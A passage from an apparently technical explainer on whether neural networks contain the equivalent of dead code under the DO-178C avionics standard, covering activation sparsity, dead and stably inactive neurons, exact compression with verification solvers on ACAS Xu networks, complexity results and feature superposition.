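Developers can raise the share. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion weights and 5,632 neurons in each feed-forward layer. With ordinary training, an average of 911 neurons per layer were active for each token. When they added a penalty for large neuron outputs, the average fell to 29, or about 0.5%, while accuracy on seven sets of questions fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. The number of active neurons still varied widely between tokens. Fragments of web addresses activated the fewest, and informative words such as "formaldehyde" were among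 those that activated the most.

All of these figures are for single tokens, so they overstate how much of the network a whole answer leaves out. Attention layers draw on earlier tokens, each of which activated its own set of neurons, and the model has to run again for every token it writes. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, counted active neurons over longer stretches of text in a transformer with six layers of 32,768 neurons:

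| Layer | Active on one token (%) | Active somewhere in 512 tokens (%) | Active somewhere in 8,192 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 |

The last layer uses 3% of its neurons for one token but almost all of them over 16 passages of text. The first layer leaves most of its neurons unused throughout. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) reports that in a newer model that reasons in writing before it answers, important neurons become active again at intervals as the text grows. A neuron that is off at one point may be needed again a few words later.

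### Almost zero

Many current language models use smooth functions such as SiLU instead of ReLU. SiLU turns a sum *z* into *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which is close to *z* for large positive sums and close to zero for large negative ones, but equals zero only when *z* does. If neuron 3 of the landing-gear network used SiLU, its sum of −0.7 in the first test would give an output of about −0.23 instead of 0. This would add about 0.35 to the final result, and the neuron's weights would all have some effect. When Cetin and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in their model, the average number of non-zero neurons per layer rose from 911 to all 5,632.

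In such models, almost every weight takes part in each output. Many contributions are tiny, however, and researchers who want to call those weights unused have to choose a threshold.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, base theirs on accuracy. For each token, they keep the largest neuron outputs, ignoring signs, until these make up a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero. They then find the largest share of outputs they can remove while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine sets of questions. In models trained only to predict text, this share ranged from 44% in a Llama model with 1 billion weights to 74% in a Gemma model with 27 billion. After that Gemma model was further trained to follow instructions, the share was 84%.

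These percentages describe how much a model can do without on a single token. The method makes a new selection for every token, so the percentages do not identify neurons that developers could delete. They also varied considerably between sets of questions, and would have been different with a tolerance of 2% instead of 1%. A model could also lose something important with only a small loss of accuracy, because a function as rare as the exception at 777 feet could disappear entirely without affecting the average.

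A fixed cut-off that ignores small outputs can miss effects that matter in total. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set neurons in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, to zero one at a time and measured how the accuracy and error changed for each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, while the half that activated it least accounted for about 23%. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a high cut-off would have hidden its response to the animals.

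Numerical precision can affect even which neuron outputs count as zero. Szatkowski and colleagues noticed that when one neuron's output is enormous, the smallest outputs in the same layer can behave like zeros, which they attribute to rounding. Identifying dead code doesn't require deciding how small an amount of activity counts as none, because a line of code either runs or doesn't.

### Neurons that stay off throughout a sample

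Neurons are often off for a single token. A closer parallel to an unexecuted line is a dead neuron, which is never active on any input in a sample. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU models with between 125 million and 66 billion weights. Their sample had more than 20 million tokens and included encyclopedia articles, mathematics, computer code, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

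Voita and colleagues point out that such neurons may be impossible to activate or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Their other findings show that the second possibility is realistic. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each responded almost exclusively to a handful of tokens. One of them detected the word "weather" in its various spellings and would have looked dead in any text without that word. Other neurons were active only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of content.

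Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, inspected two more recent models. Rnj-1, from the company Essential AI, has 8.3 billion weights and uses a smooth function, so they could not simply look for zeros. They counted a neuron as dead if it met both of these conditions:

- its average output was below 5% of the median for its layer
- its share of the training signal (the weight changes that further training would make) was below 1% of the average share

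About 5,630 of the model's 524,288 neurons met both conditions, and nearly all of them were in the early layers. Dewulf and colleagues repeated the count on four datasets, two of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. At least 99.7% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four. In the second model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28.6% of the neurons in the first layer were dead, and again almost exactly the same neurons were dead regardless of the data.

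This agreement makes it unlikely that the neurons respond to a specialty such as mathematics and were tested only on prose. It is weaker evidence against rare triggers, because four large collections of ordinary text can all lack the same unusual input, just as 1,000 ordinary digits lacked the white square that Usman and colleagues had trained their network to respond to. Dewulf and colleagues also call their check preliminary. They had only the finished models, and a neuron with little training signal could hold something that the model learned long ago and no longer needs to adjust.

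### How neurons die

The derivatives explain how a ReLU neuron can become stuck. Suppose one training step changed both of neuron 1's input weights to −1. Its sum would then be −*g* − *h*, which is never positive, so all three of its weights would have a derivative of zero on every flight. The training algorithm uses the derivatives to calculate how to change the weights, and derivatives of zero would not lead it to change them back. In a deeper network, changes in earlier layers can alter the neuron's inputs enough to switch it on.

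Wild and Anderson suspect that neurons switch off because of the kind of representation each layer learns. They doubt the usual explanation, that neurons die by accident when an unusual batch of examples pushes them too far. Such accidents should be most common when the training steps are largest, but few neurons in their model switched off during the first 8,000 steps, which included that period. Many switched off soon afterwards. In the first layer, 84% of neurons went from active to inactive during training, compared with 4% in the last layer. Another 12% of the last layer's neurons were inactive in the first batch but active by the end.

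They also tested whether the model still needed the inactive neurons. At step 50,000 of a million, they took every neuron that was inactive throughout one batch, about 30% of the total, and held it at zero for the rest of training. This did not change accuracy, but doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse. Wild and Anderson also trained a new model whose layers had only as many neurons as an earlier one had ended up using. Each layer again left about the same share unused, and the new model performed substantially worse, so the number of neurons a layer ends up using does not show how many it needs.

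Penalties for large outputs kill neurons more directly. In the model with 29 active neurons per layer, Cetin and colleagues found that more than 30% of neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. Most of them had died within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. Mixing a little random noise into the input weights of these neurons after each step revived nearly all of them, and accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%.

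Dewulf and colleagues attribute the neuron deaths in their own experiments to Muon, a popular algorithm for turning derivatives into weight changes. Muon evens out the overall pattern of changes in a layer but does not guarantee that every neuron gets changes of the same size. A neuron with small derivatives gets small changes, so it keeps contributing little and its derivatives stay small. When they added a step that equalized the size of the changes across neurons, no neurons died. Their theory also predicts that Muon should not kill neurons in layers with fewer neurons than inputs, and they found no dead neurons in the layers of Laguna-XS.2 that have this shape.

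Developers do not intend any of the possible causes. Dead neurons therefore meet part of DO-178C's definition of dead code, because they arise by accident during development and serve no requirement. The definition also requires that the code cannot run in operation, and none of these studies shows that a neuron meets this condition.

### Weights that matter every time

At the opposite extreme, nearly everything a model does depends on a few weights. Yu and colleagues identified these in 2025 and called them super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment by setting the listed weights to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among.

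In OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In the smaller OLMo-1B, it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on simple science questions fell from 61% to 27%, where guessing would score about 25%. Performance collapsed similarly in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether these weights matter only for certain texts. They ran 1,000 samples through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activity every time. It is therefore about right to say that every output involves weights like these.

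Super weights are hard to recognise, however. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen only for their large values and found no measurable effect. A large weight may be vital or irrelevant, so an assessor could not pick out the important weights by reading the weights file.

### One test and many tests

In a ReLU network, a single token can leave billions of weights without influence, and different tokens leave out different ones. A record of what each test exercised is therefore informative for these networks. It would be worthless if every test exercised the whole network, which the claim about weights was supposed to show.

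Over a realistic set of tests, most neurons in most layers become active at some point, and in networks with smooth activation functions nearly every neuron contributes at least slightly to every output. Neurons that stay inactive throughout the tests are candidates for removal, but removing them may not remove an unwanted function. That function could use neurons that ordinary inputs activate all the time, because networks often use the same neurons for several purposes.

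A larger sample gives stronger evidence that a candidate neuron is dead, but cannot prove it. Suppose a neuron becomes active once in 100 million tokens on average, and treat the tokens as independent. The chance that it stays off throughout a sample of 20 million is about 82%, so a study as large as the OPT study would probably list it as dead. Over a billion tokens of use, it would be active about ten times. To rule out such rare activity, developers would need a proof that covers every input the network can receive.

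## Neurons proved never to fire

Showing that a neuron never fires requires a proof that covers every input the network can receive, because even a very large sample could miss an input that activates it. Researchers can produce such proofs for small networks, and the neurons they identify are the closest counterpart of dead code. The earliest results, however, concern neurons that are always active but add nothing of their own.

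### Neurons that a tanh network can lose

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann worked out when a network with a single layer of neurons between its inputs and its output has more neurons than it needs. His networks use tanh, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1 and has the property that tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). With one input *x*, such a network computes:

output = *d* + *a*(1) × tanh(*b*(1) × *x* + *c*(1)) + *a*(2) × tanh(*b*(2) × *x* + *c*(2)) + …

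For each neuron, *b* is the incoming weight, *c* the bias and *a* the outgoing weight, while *d* is the bias of the output. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, lists Sussmann's four conditions. If any of them holds, an engineer can remove one neuron without changing the output for any *x*:

| Condition | Example | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight | 0 × tanh(2*x* + 1) | Nothing, because the term is always 0 |
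| Zero incoming weight | 3 × tanh(0 × *x* + 0.5) | The constant 1.39, added to *d* |
| Duplicate neurons | 2 × tanh(*x* + 1) + 5 × tanh(*x* + 1) | 7 × tanh(*x* + 1) |
| Mirrored neurons | 2 × tanh(*x* + 1) + 5 × tanh(−*x* − 1) | −3 × tanh(*x* + 1) |

One removal can lead to another. If both outgoing weights in the last row were 2, the merged neuron would have an outgoing weight of zero and could also be removed.

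Sussmann also proved the converse, that if none of the four conditions holds, no network of this type with fewer neurons computes the same function. Farrugia-Roberts describes a way to check the conditions by sorting the neurons by incoming weight and bias, which brings duplicates and mirrored neurons together. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons. In this one respect, a simple network is easier to check than a program. Bagnara and colleagues think nobody can in practice prove that a program is free of effectless code.

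These redundant neurons are like line 6 of the landing-gear program, which runs every time but has no effect. Tanh has no off state, so none of them is like line 7, which never runs.

A trained network will rarely meet any of the conditions exactly. The probability is zero for weights picked at random, although Farrugia-Roberts points out that training does not pick weights at random. Near misses are more plausible, such as two neurons with the same bias and incoming weights of 1 and 1.001, but merging them changes the output slightly. Farrugia-Roberts also asked how small a network could become if every weight were free to move by a small fixed amount. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

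### Always off and always on

ReLU does have an off state, so a ReLU neuron can resemble line 7. Whether it does depends on the domain, the set of inputs that the network can receive. In the landing-gear network, *g* is 0 or 1, and *h* might range from 0 to 10, which is 10,000 feet. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, use these definitions:

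- A neuron is **stably inactive** if the maximum of its weighted sum over the domain is zero or less.
- A neuron is **stably active** if the minimum of its weighted sum over the domain is zero or more.

All other neurons are unstable. None of the three neurons in the landing-gear network is stably inactive, so suppose that training had left it with a fourth, which has a weight of 0 on *g*, −1 on *h* and −20 to the output:

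| Neuron | Sum | Minimum | Maximum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *g* − *h* | −10 | 1 | Unstable |
| 2 | *g* + *h* | 0 | 11 | Stably active |
| 3 | *h* − *g* | −1 | 10 | Unstable |
| 4 | −*h* | −10 | 0 | Stably inactive |

Neuron 4 has a large outgoing weight, but the weight has no effect because the neuron never fires. An engineer can delete the neuron by removing its row of incoming weights, its bias, and its column of outgoing weights, as *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes. The other weights stay the same, and the network needs no further training.

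Neuron 2 can also be removed if its contribution is replaced. Its sum is never negative, so ReLU never changes it, and the neuron always adds −0.5 × (*g* + *h*) to the output. Direct connections from the two inputs to the output, each with a weight of −0.5, would add the same amount.

Neurons 1 and 3 switch on and off, but the network does not need them either. Together they contribute 1.5 × max(0, *g* − *h*) − 1.5 × max(0, *h* − *g*), which always equals 1.5 × (*g* − *h*). *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) applies the same identity in reverse, using two ReLU neurons to imitate a neuron without ReLU. A search for stable neurons would miss this redundancy because it finds only neurons that never change state.

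### How a solver proves that a neuron is off

The maximum is easy to find in the first layer, because the sum is largest when each input is at one end of its range. In later layers, the inputs are the outputs of other neurons and depend on one another.

Suppose the landing-gear network had a second layer with a neuron 5, whose weights are 1 on neuron 1, 1 on neuron 3 and −1 on neuron 2. Neuron 1 outputs at most 1, neuron 3 at most 10 and neuron 2 at least 0, so the weighted sum is at most 11. This method, called interval bound propagation, is fast and never underestimates the maximum, but here the bound is positive, so it does not prove that neuron 5 never fires. The bound is also too high, because neurons 1 and 3 are never on at the same time and so the three extremes cannot occur together.

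A mixed-integer linear program keeps track of such connections. It describes each earlier neuron by its sum *z*, its output *p*, an auxiliary number *n* and a switch *q*:

- *z* = *p* − *n*
- 0 ≤ *p* ≤ *M* × *q*
- 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *M* × (1 − *q*)
- *q* is either 0 or 1

*M* is a constant at least as large as any value that *p* or *n* can take. If *q* is 1, *n* must be 0, so the output equals the sum and neither is negative. If *q* is 0, the output must be 0 and the sum cannot be positive. The constraints therefore reproduce ReLU exactly, and everything in them is linear except the switches. A solver then searches the domain for the input that maximizes neuron 5's sum.

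Neuron 2 is stably active and needs no switch. That leaves the switches of neurons 1 and 3, with four combinations:

- If neuron 1 is on and neuron 3 is off, *g* is at least *h*, and the sum of neuron 5 is (*g* − *h*) − (*g* + *h*) = −2*h*.
- If neuron 1 is off and neuron 3 is on, *h* is at least *g*, and the sum is −2*g*.
- If both switches have the same value, *g* equals *h*, and the sum is again −2*g*.

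None of these is ever positive on the domain, so neuron 5 is stably inactive.

Each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of combinations. Solvers avoid checking most of them by first letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an easier problem whose maximum is at least as high as the true one, so the proof is finished if that maximum is zero or less. Otherwise, the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the procedure for each case. It can also stop as soon as it finds an input that turns the neuron on.

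### Dead neurons in collision avoidance networks

Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2020), in *Simplifying Neural Networks Using Formal Verification*, searched for such neurons in 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a system developed by the FAA to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Their tool, NNSimplify, works in three steps:

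1. It runs each network on 20,000 random inputs and crosses off every neuron that is active at least once. This left 1,069 candidates out of 13,500 neurons.
2. For each candidate, it asks a verification program called Marabou whether any input can activate the neuron. Only the layers before the neuron matter, so it leaves out the rest of the network. Each query had four hours.
3. It deletes the neurons that Marabou proved inactive, along with any others that no longer lead anywhere.

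| Result of the query | Neurons |
|---|---|
| No input activates the neuron | 535 |
| Marabou found an input that does | 15 |
| No answer within four hours | 519 |

The 535 deleted neurons are 4% of the total. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 neurons, and one lost 29, almost a tenth of its 300.

All other neurons fired at least once, so even if every unanswered query concerned a neuron that never fires, at most about 8% of the neurons would be inactive. Of the 550 candidates with an answer, 15 (about 3%) could fire even though none of the 20,000 random inputs had activated them.

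The proofs strictly show only that a neuron's output stays below 0.01. Marabou could not handle the condition that an output differs from zero, so Gokulanathan and colleagues used it to check whether the output could reach 0.01 instead. They tried thresholds from 0.00001 to 0.1 on one network and removed almost the same neurons each time, which suggests that a neuron in these networks either stays at zero or reaches much larger values. This still does not prove that the pruned network is exactly equivalent to the original.

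The proofs show that the system cannot use these neurons in operation, which silence on a sample could not show. The neurons therefore come very close to being dead code as DO-178C defines it. In networks of this kind, developers can find parts that never run, so the argument that they cannot is wrong here.

### Exact compression

Exact compression means shrinking a network while provably preserving its output on every input in the domain. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) tried it on networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two layers of 25, 50 or 100 ReLU neurons. The domain was every possible 784-pixel image, with each pixel anywhere from black to white.

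They trained some of the networks with ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights towards zero. The results for two layers of 100 neurons, averaged over 31 networks per row, were:

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy (%) | Removed from layer 1 | Removed from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14 | 18.6 | 11.1 |
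| 0.0005 | 97.14 | 36.7 | 24.9 |

No neurons could be removed from the networks trained without the penalty, whatever their size. A mild penalty made about 15% of the neurons removable and slightly improved accuracy. The amount of dead code in a network of this type therefore depends heavily on its training.

The 2021 method is much faster than earlier ones, which solved a separate problem for every neuron. Serra and colleagues used the fact that two inputs are enough to disprove a neuron's stability, one that turns it on and one that turns it off, and that the same input can serve for many neurons. Their program first lists the neurons that are always on or always off across the training data. The solver then looks for an input that changes the state of as many listed neurons as possible, and the program removes those neurons from the list. These steps repeat until no input can change any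 remaining neuron, which proves that all the remaining neurons are stable.

This method was typically 183 times faster than the earlier one on networks that classify small photographs. It worked for networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, although most runs on larger networks that classify digits exceeded the three-hour limit. When Serra and colleagues trained sufficiently large digit classifiers with the most ℓ1 regularisation that left accuracy no worse than training without it, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections.

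They also compared their method with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Connections into or out of stably inactive neurons had no effect, but some had weights so large that magnitude pruning would have kept them until 99% of all connections were gone. Neuron 4's outgoing weight of −20 is an extreme example.

Later researchers have removed stable neurons from much larger networks, but mostly to speed up other proofs. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) reduced a network with 286,820 ReLU neurons to about 7,200 on average, in three and a half seconds. They deleted the neurons that were always inactive and merged those that were always active into a smaller number. Each reduction applied only to one photograph with tiny changes to its pixels, so for another photograph they had to start again from the full network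 and could end up with a different set of neurons. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) also removes stable neurons before it tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer.

### How hard the question is

The 519 unanswered queries reflect a general difficulty. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies whether any input that meets one set of conditions leads to an output that meets another. It repairs flaws in earlier proofs that this problem is NP-complete, and shows that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network ever gives a positive output is also NP-complete. Zhong and colleagues conclude that checking whether a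 neuron is stable is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems.

The reason is that a network can represent a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and the task is to satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Sälzer and Lange turn each variable into an input, each clause into a neuron that outputs 1 when the clause is satisfied, and the whole list into a sum. An input could also be a fraction, so they add a pair of neurons that compute:

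max(0, ½ − *x*) + max(0, *x* − ½) − ½

This is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out fractions. With 50 clauses, the sum can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A ReLU neuron placed after the sum, with a bias just above −50, can fire only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for recognising neurons that never fire would therefore solve every such puzzle.

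Finding the smallest equivalent network is no easier in general. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) reports that computing the minimum number of neurons for a given function and tolerance is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even with only one input. The quick procedure that follows from Sussmann's conditions applies only to a single layer of tanh neurons.

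All these results concern the worst case, and solvers often do much better, as the 535 proofs for ACAS Xu show. A ReLU network has no loops, so its neurons can be on or off in only finitely many combinations, and a computer can quickly check whether any input produces a given combination. Given enough time, a solver can therefore always determine whether a neuron can fire, whereas no algorithm can determine for every line of every program whether that line can run.

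For language models that advantage is theoretical. Nemotron-H-8B, the model that Zhu and colleagues measured, has 516,096 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone. Its attention layers also multiply signals together, which the linear constraints above cannot express. Models that use smooth activation functions such as SiLU normally have no neurons that could be proved never to fire.

### Inside and outside the domain

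A proof that a neuron never fires holds only for the domain it covers. Neuron 4 is off as long as the height is not negative. Suppose a faulty altimeter reads −100 feet with the gear up, so that *h* is −0.1. Neuron 4 then outputs 0.1, which lowers the network's result from 1.2 to −0.8. The warning stays off, though it would switch on if the neuron were removed.

Exact compression would delete neuron 4. The original and compressed networks would then agree over the whole domain, from 0 to 10,000 feet, but differ at −100 feet. In this case the deletion makes the aircraft safer, but it would do harm if neuron 4 prevented a bad response to a broken sensor. The proof covers only heights within the domain, so it does not show whether the deletion helps or harms outside it.

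Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, measured how much the domain matters. They searched the same 45 ACAS Xu networks over the whole domain and found that 4.2% of the neurons were stable, meaning always active or always inactive. Then they cut the range of each of the five inputs into eight, which divided the domain into 32,768 parts, and searched each part separately. In an average part, a solver given ten seconds per neuron found that 67.3% of the neurons were stable.

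A more thorough search on 50 of these parts removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons, including some that were not stable but whose removal did not change which output had the highest score. In some parts it removed every neuron, so a single weighted sum of the inputs was enough. Few neurons are stable everywhere, however. Most neurons that are unnecessary in one situation are used in another, so they correspond to code inside an "if" statement rather than dead code.

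An assessor therefore has to agree on the input domain before accepting any proof. This is manageable for a collision avoidance network because each of its five inputs has a physical range. Developers can also enforce those ranges with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any reading outside them, and they can write a requirement and tests for that code.

Images are more difficult because nobody has a formula for the images that a camera can produce. The domain that Serra and colleagues used for digits consists overwhelmingly of noise that nobody would ever scan, and a neuron that responds only to noise still counts as unstable. They also tried limiting the total brightness of an image to between 15 and 320 instead of between 0 and 784. This cut the running time by about 18% on average where the runs finished in time, but most images within those limits are still noise. Few neurons turn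 out to be removable over a broad domain, but a narrow one may leave out inputs that will occur.

Whether ordinary code is reachable can also depend on the domain. If each neuron of the landing-gear network is written out separately, the line that sets neuron 2 to zero is unreachable only because heights are never negative. But line 7 of the original program is unreachable for every height and gear position, including impossible ones.

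### What removing these neurons achieves

Exact compression cannot remove an unwanted function that some input in the domain can trigger. By definition, the smaller network must give the same output as the original on every input in that domain, including those the original gets wrong.

Usman and colleagues trained a digit reader to answer "7" whenever an image has a white square in the corner. Such an image is still a combination of 784 pixels between black and white, so it lies within the domain that Serra and colleagues used. Compressing the network exactly over that domain would produce a smaller network that also answers "7" to these images. Likewise, if a network had learned the exception at 777 feet, exact compression would preserve it, since 777 feet is a possible height.

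Removing dead code from an ordinary program does not change its present behaviour either. Deleting line 7 affects behaviour only if an engineer later raises the limit on line 3. Deleting a stably inactive neuron can similarly matter later, because a deleted neuron cannot fire if the aircraft gets a new altimeter with a wider range, if someone deliberately feeds the network impossible readings, or if developers retrain the earlier layers. Deleting line 7 also leaves a reviewer with one rule fewer to understand, but an ACAS Xu network with 288 neurons is as obscure as one with 300.

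The check in DO-178C is also meant to expose functions that nobody asked for, and dead code is of little help with that, even in ordinary software. The line about 777 feet is not dead, since a real flight could reach it. Its counterparts in the ACAS Xu experiment are the 15 neurons that were silent on 20,000 random inputs but that Marabou managed to activate. For each of them, Marabou produced an input that the tests had not covered. NNSimplify keeps these neurons, since it is designed to make networks smaller. An assessor would find those 15 inputs more useful than the 535 proofs, because each input is a specific situation in which someone can check whether the network gives the right advice. Most of them may be harmless, since a neuron that fires rarely is not necessarily doing anything wrong.

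Some methods do change what a network does on rare inputs. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that finds neurons that are almost always off, for example on at least 99% of a sample, shifts their biases until they are provably off throughout the domain, and then removes them. This could erase an exception at 777 feet that depended on such a neuron. It could equally erase a rare response that a requirement calls for, and how often the neuron was active in the sample does not show which of the two it produces.

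Even then, the unwanted function would have to depend on neurons that don't fire the rest of the time, and the digit reader with the white square had no such neurons.

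## How one set of weights serves many functions

The digit reader's rule about the white square had to use neurons that also helped read digits. This sharing is the more serious part of the argument against searching for dead code. Even if most neurons are off for a given input, the active ones may serve several functions at once, in which case a function that nobody asked for needs no neurons of its own.

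Ordinary programs share code too. Ten functions may use the same square-root routine, and deleting it would break all ten. But each function has its own line that calls the routine, so a developer can remove an unwanted function by deleting its line and keep the routine for the others. An unwanted function in a network may have no equivalent part to delete.

### Patterns instead of places

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local and distributed representations. In a local representation, each thing has its own neuron, while in a distributed one, each thing is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. An inactive pattern does not exist anywhere, but the network can re-create it from the strengths of its connections. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has a separate location in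 the network.

A network learns something new by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. The changes add up for the new item and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones, but they also affect similar items. In the chapter's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Because its pattern for gorillas is similar, it now also rates gorillas as more likely to like onions, although nobody taught it anything about gorillas. An unwanted function can likewise arise as a by-product of a wanted one. Hinton and colleagues describe how further learning corrects such a mistake. If the network learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it adjusts many weights without deleting any, and its estimate for gorillas falls.

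### Why features can share neurons

Researchers now usually describe what a network represents in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning that when the feature is present, the outputs of a layer's neurons shift in fixed proportions, for example up by 0.6 in one neuron and down by 0.8 in another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

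Even one neuron can carry two features if they are rarely present together. Suppose its output is 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are. The shared neurons in this example and the next ones only add, without ReLU, so their outputs can be negative. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how many mistakes this causes in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, both are present with probability *p*². They then cancel out and the network misses both, so it makes 2*p*² mistakes per input on average. If the neuron is reserved for one feature, the network always misses the other and makes *p* mistakes per input on average. When *p* is 5%, that is 50 mistakes in 10,000 inputs with sharing and 500 without.

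Training can produce such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often present, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

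### Three features in two neurons

The price of sharing is interference, which means that a reading of one feature picks up traces of others. It is easiest to calculate for three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Weight to neuron 1 | Weight to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their weights on each neuron. For A and B, this is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. For B and C, it is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and for A and C it is also −0.5.

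The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two outputs by that feature's weights, adding the results, and applying ReLU. If only A is present, the neurons output 1 and 0. The sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and ReLU changes the negative sums to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that three features can pass through two neurons without error this way if only one is present at a time. If A and B are both present, the next layer reads 0.5 for each. If all three are equally present, the outputs cancel, and the network cannot distinguish this case from an input with no features.

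Now delete one of the neurons:

| Only this feature is present | Both neurons | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A reads 1 | Nothing reads above 0 | A reads 1 |
| B | B reads 1 | B reads 0.75 | B and C both read 0.25 |
| C | C reads 1 | C reads 0.75 | B and C both read 0.25 |

Suppose B is the function nobody asked for. Deleting neuron 1 destroys A and leaves B working at three-quarters of its strength. Deleting neuron 2 leaves the network unable to distinguish B from C. An engineer could remove B by setting its own two weights to zero, but only because each feature in this small example has its own input. In the middle of a large network, features usually arrive mixed, and one weight may carry several of them.

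A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If two features have a neuron each and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the directions stay perpendicular and the next layer can still read both features perfectly, but each neuron now responds to both. Deleting one neuron makes the features indistinguishable, and deleting the other halves both readings. Shi and colleagues therefore treat superposition as only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and they note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

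Interference can also produce behaviour that has no part of its own. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. Suppose features 1 and 3 are present, and feature 2, which lies between them, is not. Ignoring biases, feature 2 picks up 0.31 from each neighbour and reads 0.62, while features 1 and 3 weaken each other to 0.19, so the absent feature has the strongest reading. If feature 2 sets off an alarm, the false alarm comes from the whole arrangement, and there is no separate part that an engineer could delete to prevent it. Someone could look for such combinations on purpose. According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage's team found that as superposition formed, a small network became more than three times as vulnerable to deliberately chosen disturbances.

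### Computing with shared neurons

So far the neurons have only stored features, but a network also has to combine them, as the landing-gear program does when it checks that the aircraft is low and the gear is up. If two inputs *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, one ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 can check whether both are 1, because max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) is 1 only in that case. With a separate neuron for every pair, 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 neurons.

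*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with far fewer neurons. Each neuron connects to a random set of inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. To detect a particular pair, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs. Other pairs can activate some of these neurons, but if few inputs are on at once, they rarely activate many, so the average stays close to zero unless both inputs are on.

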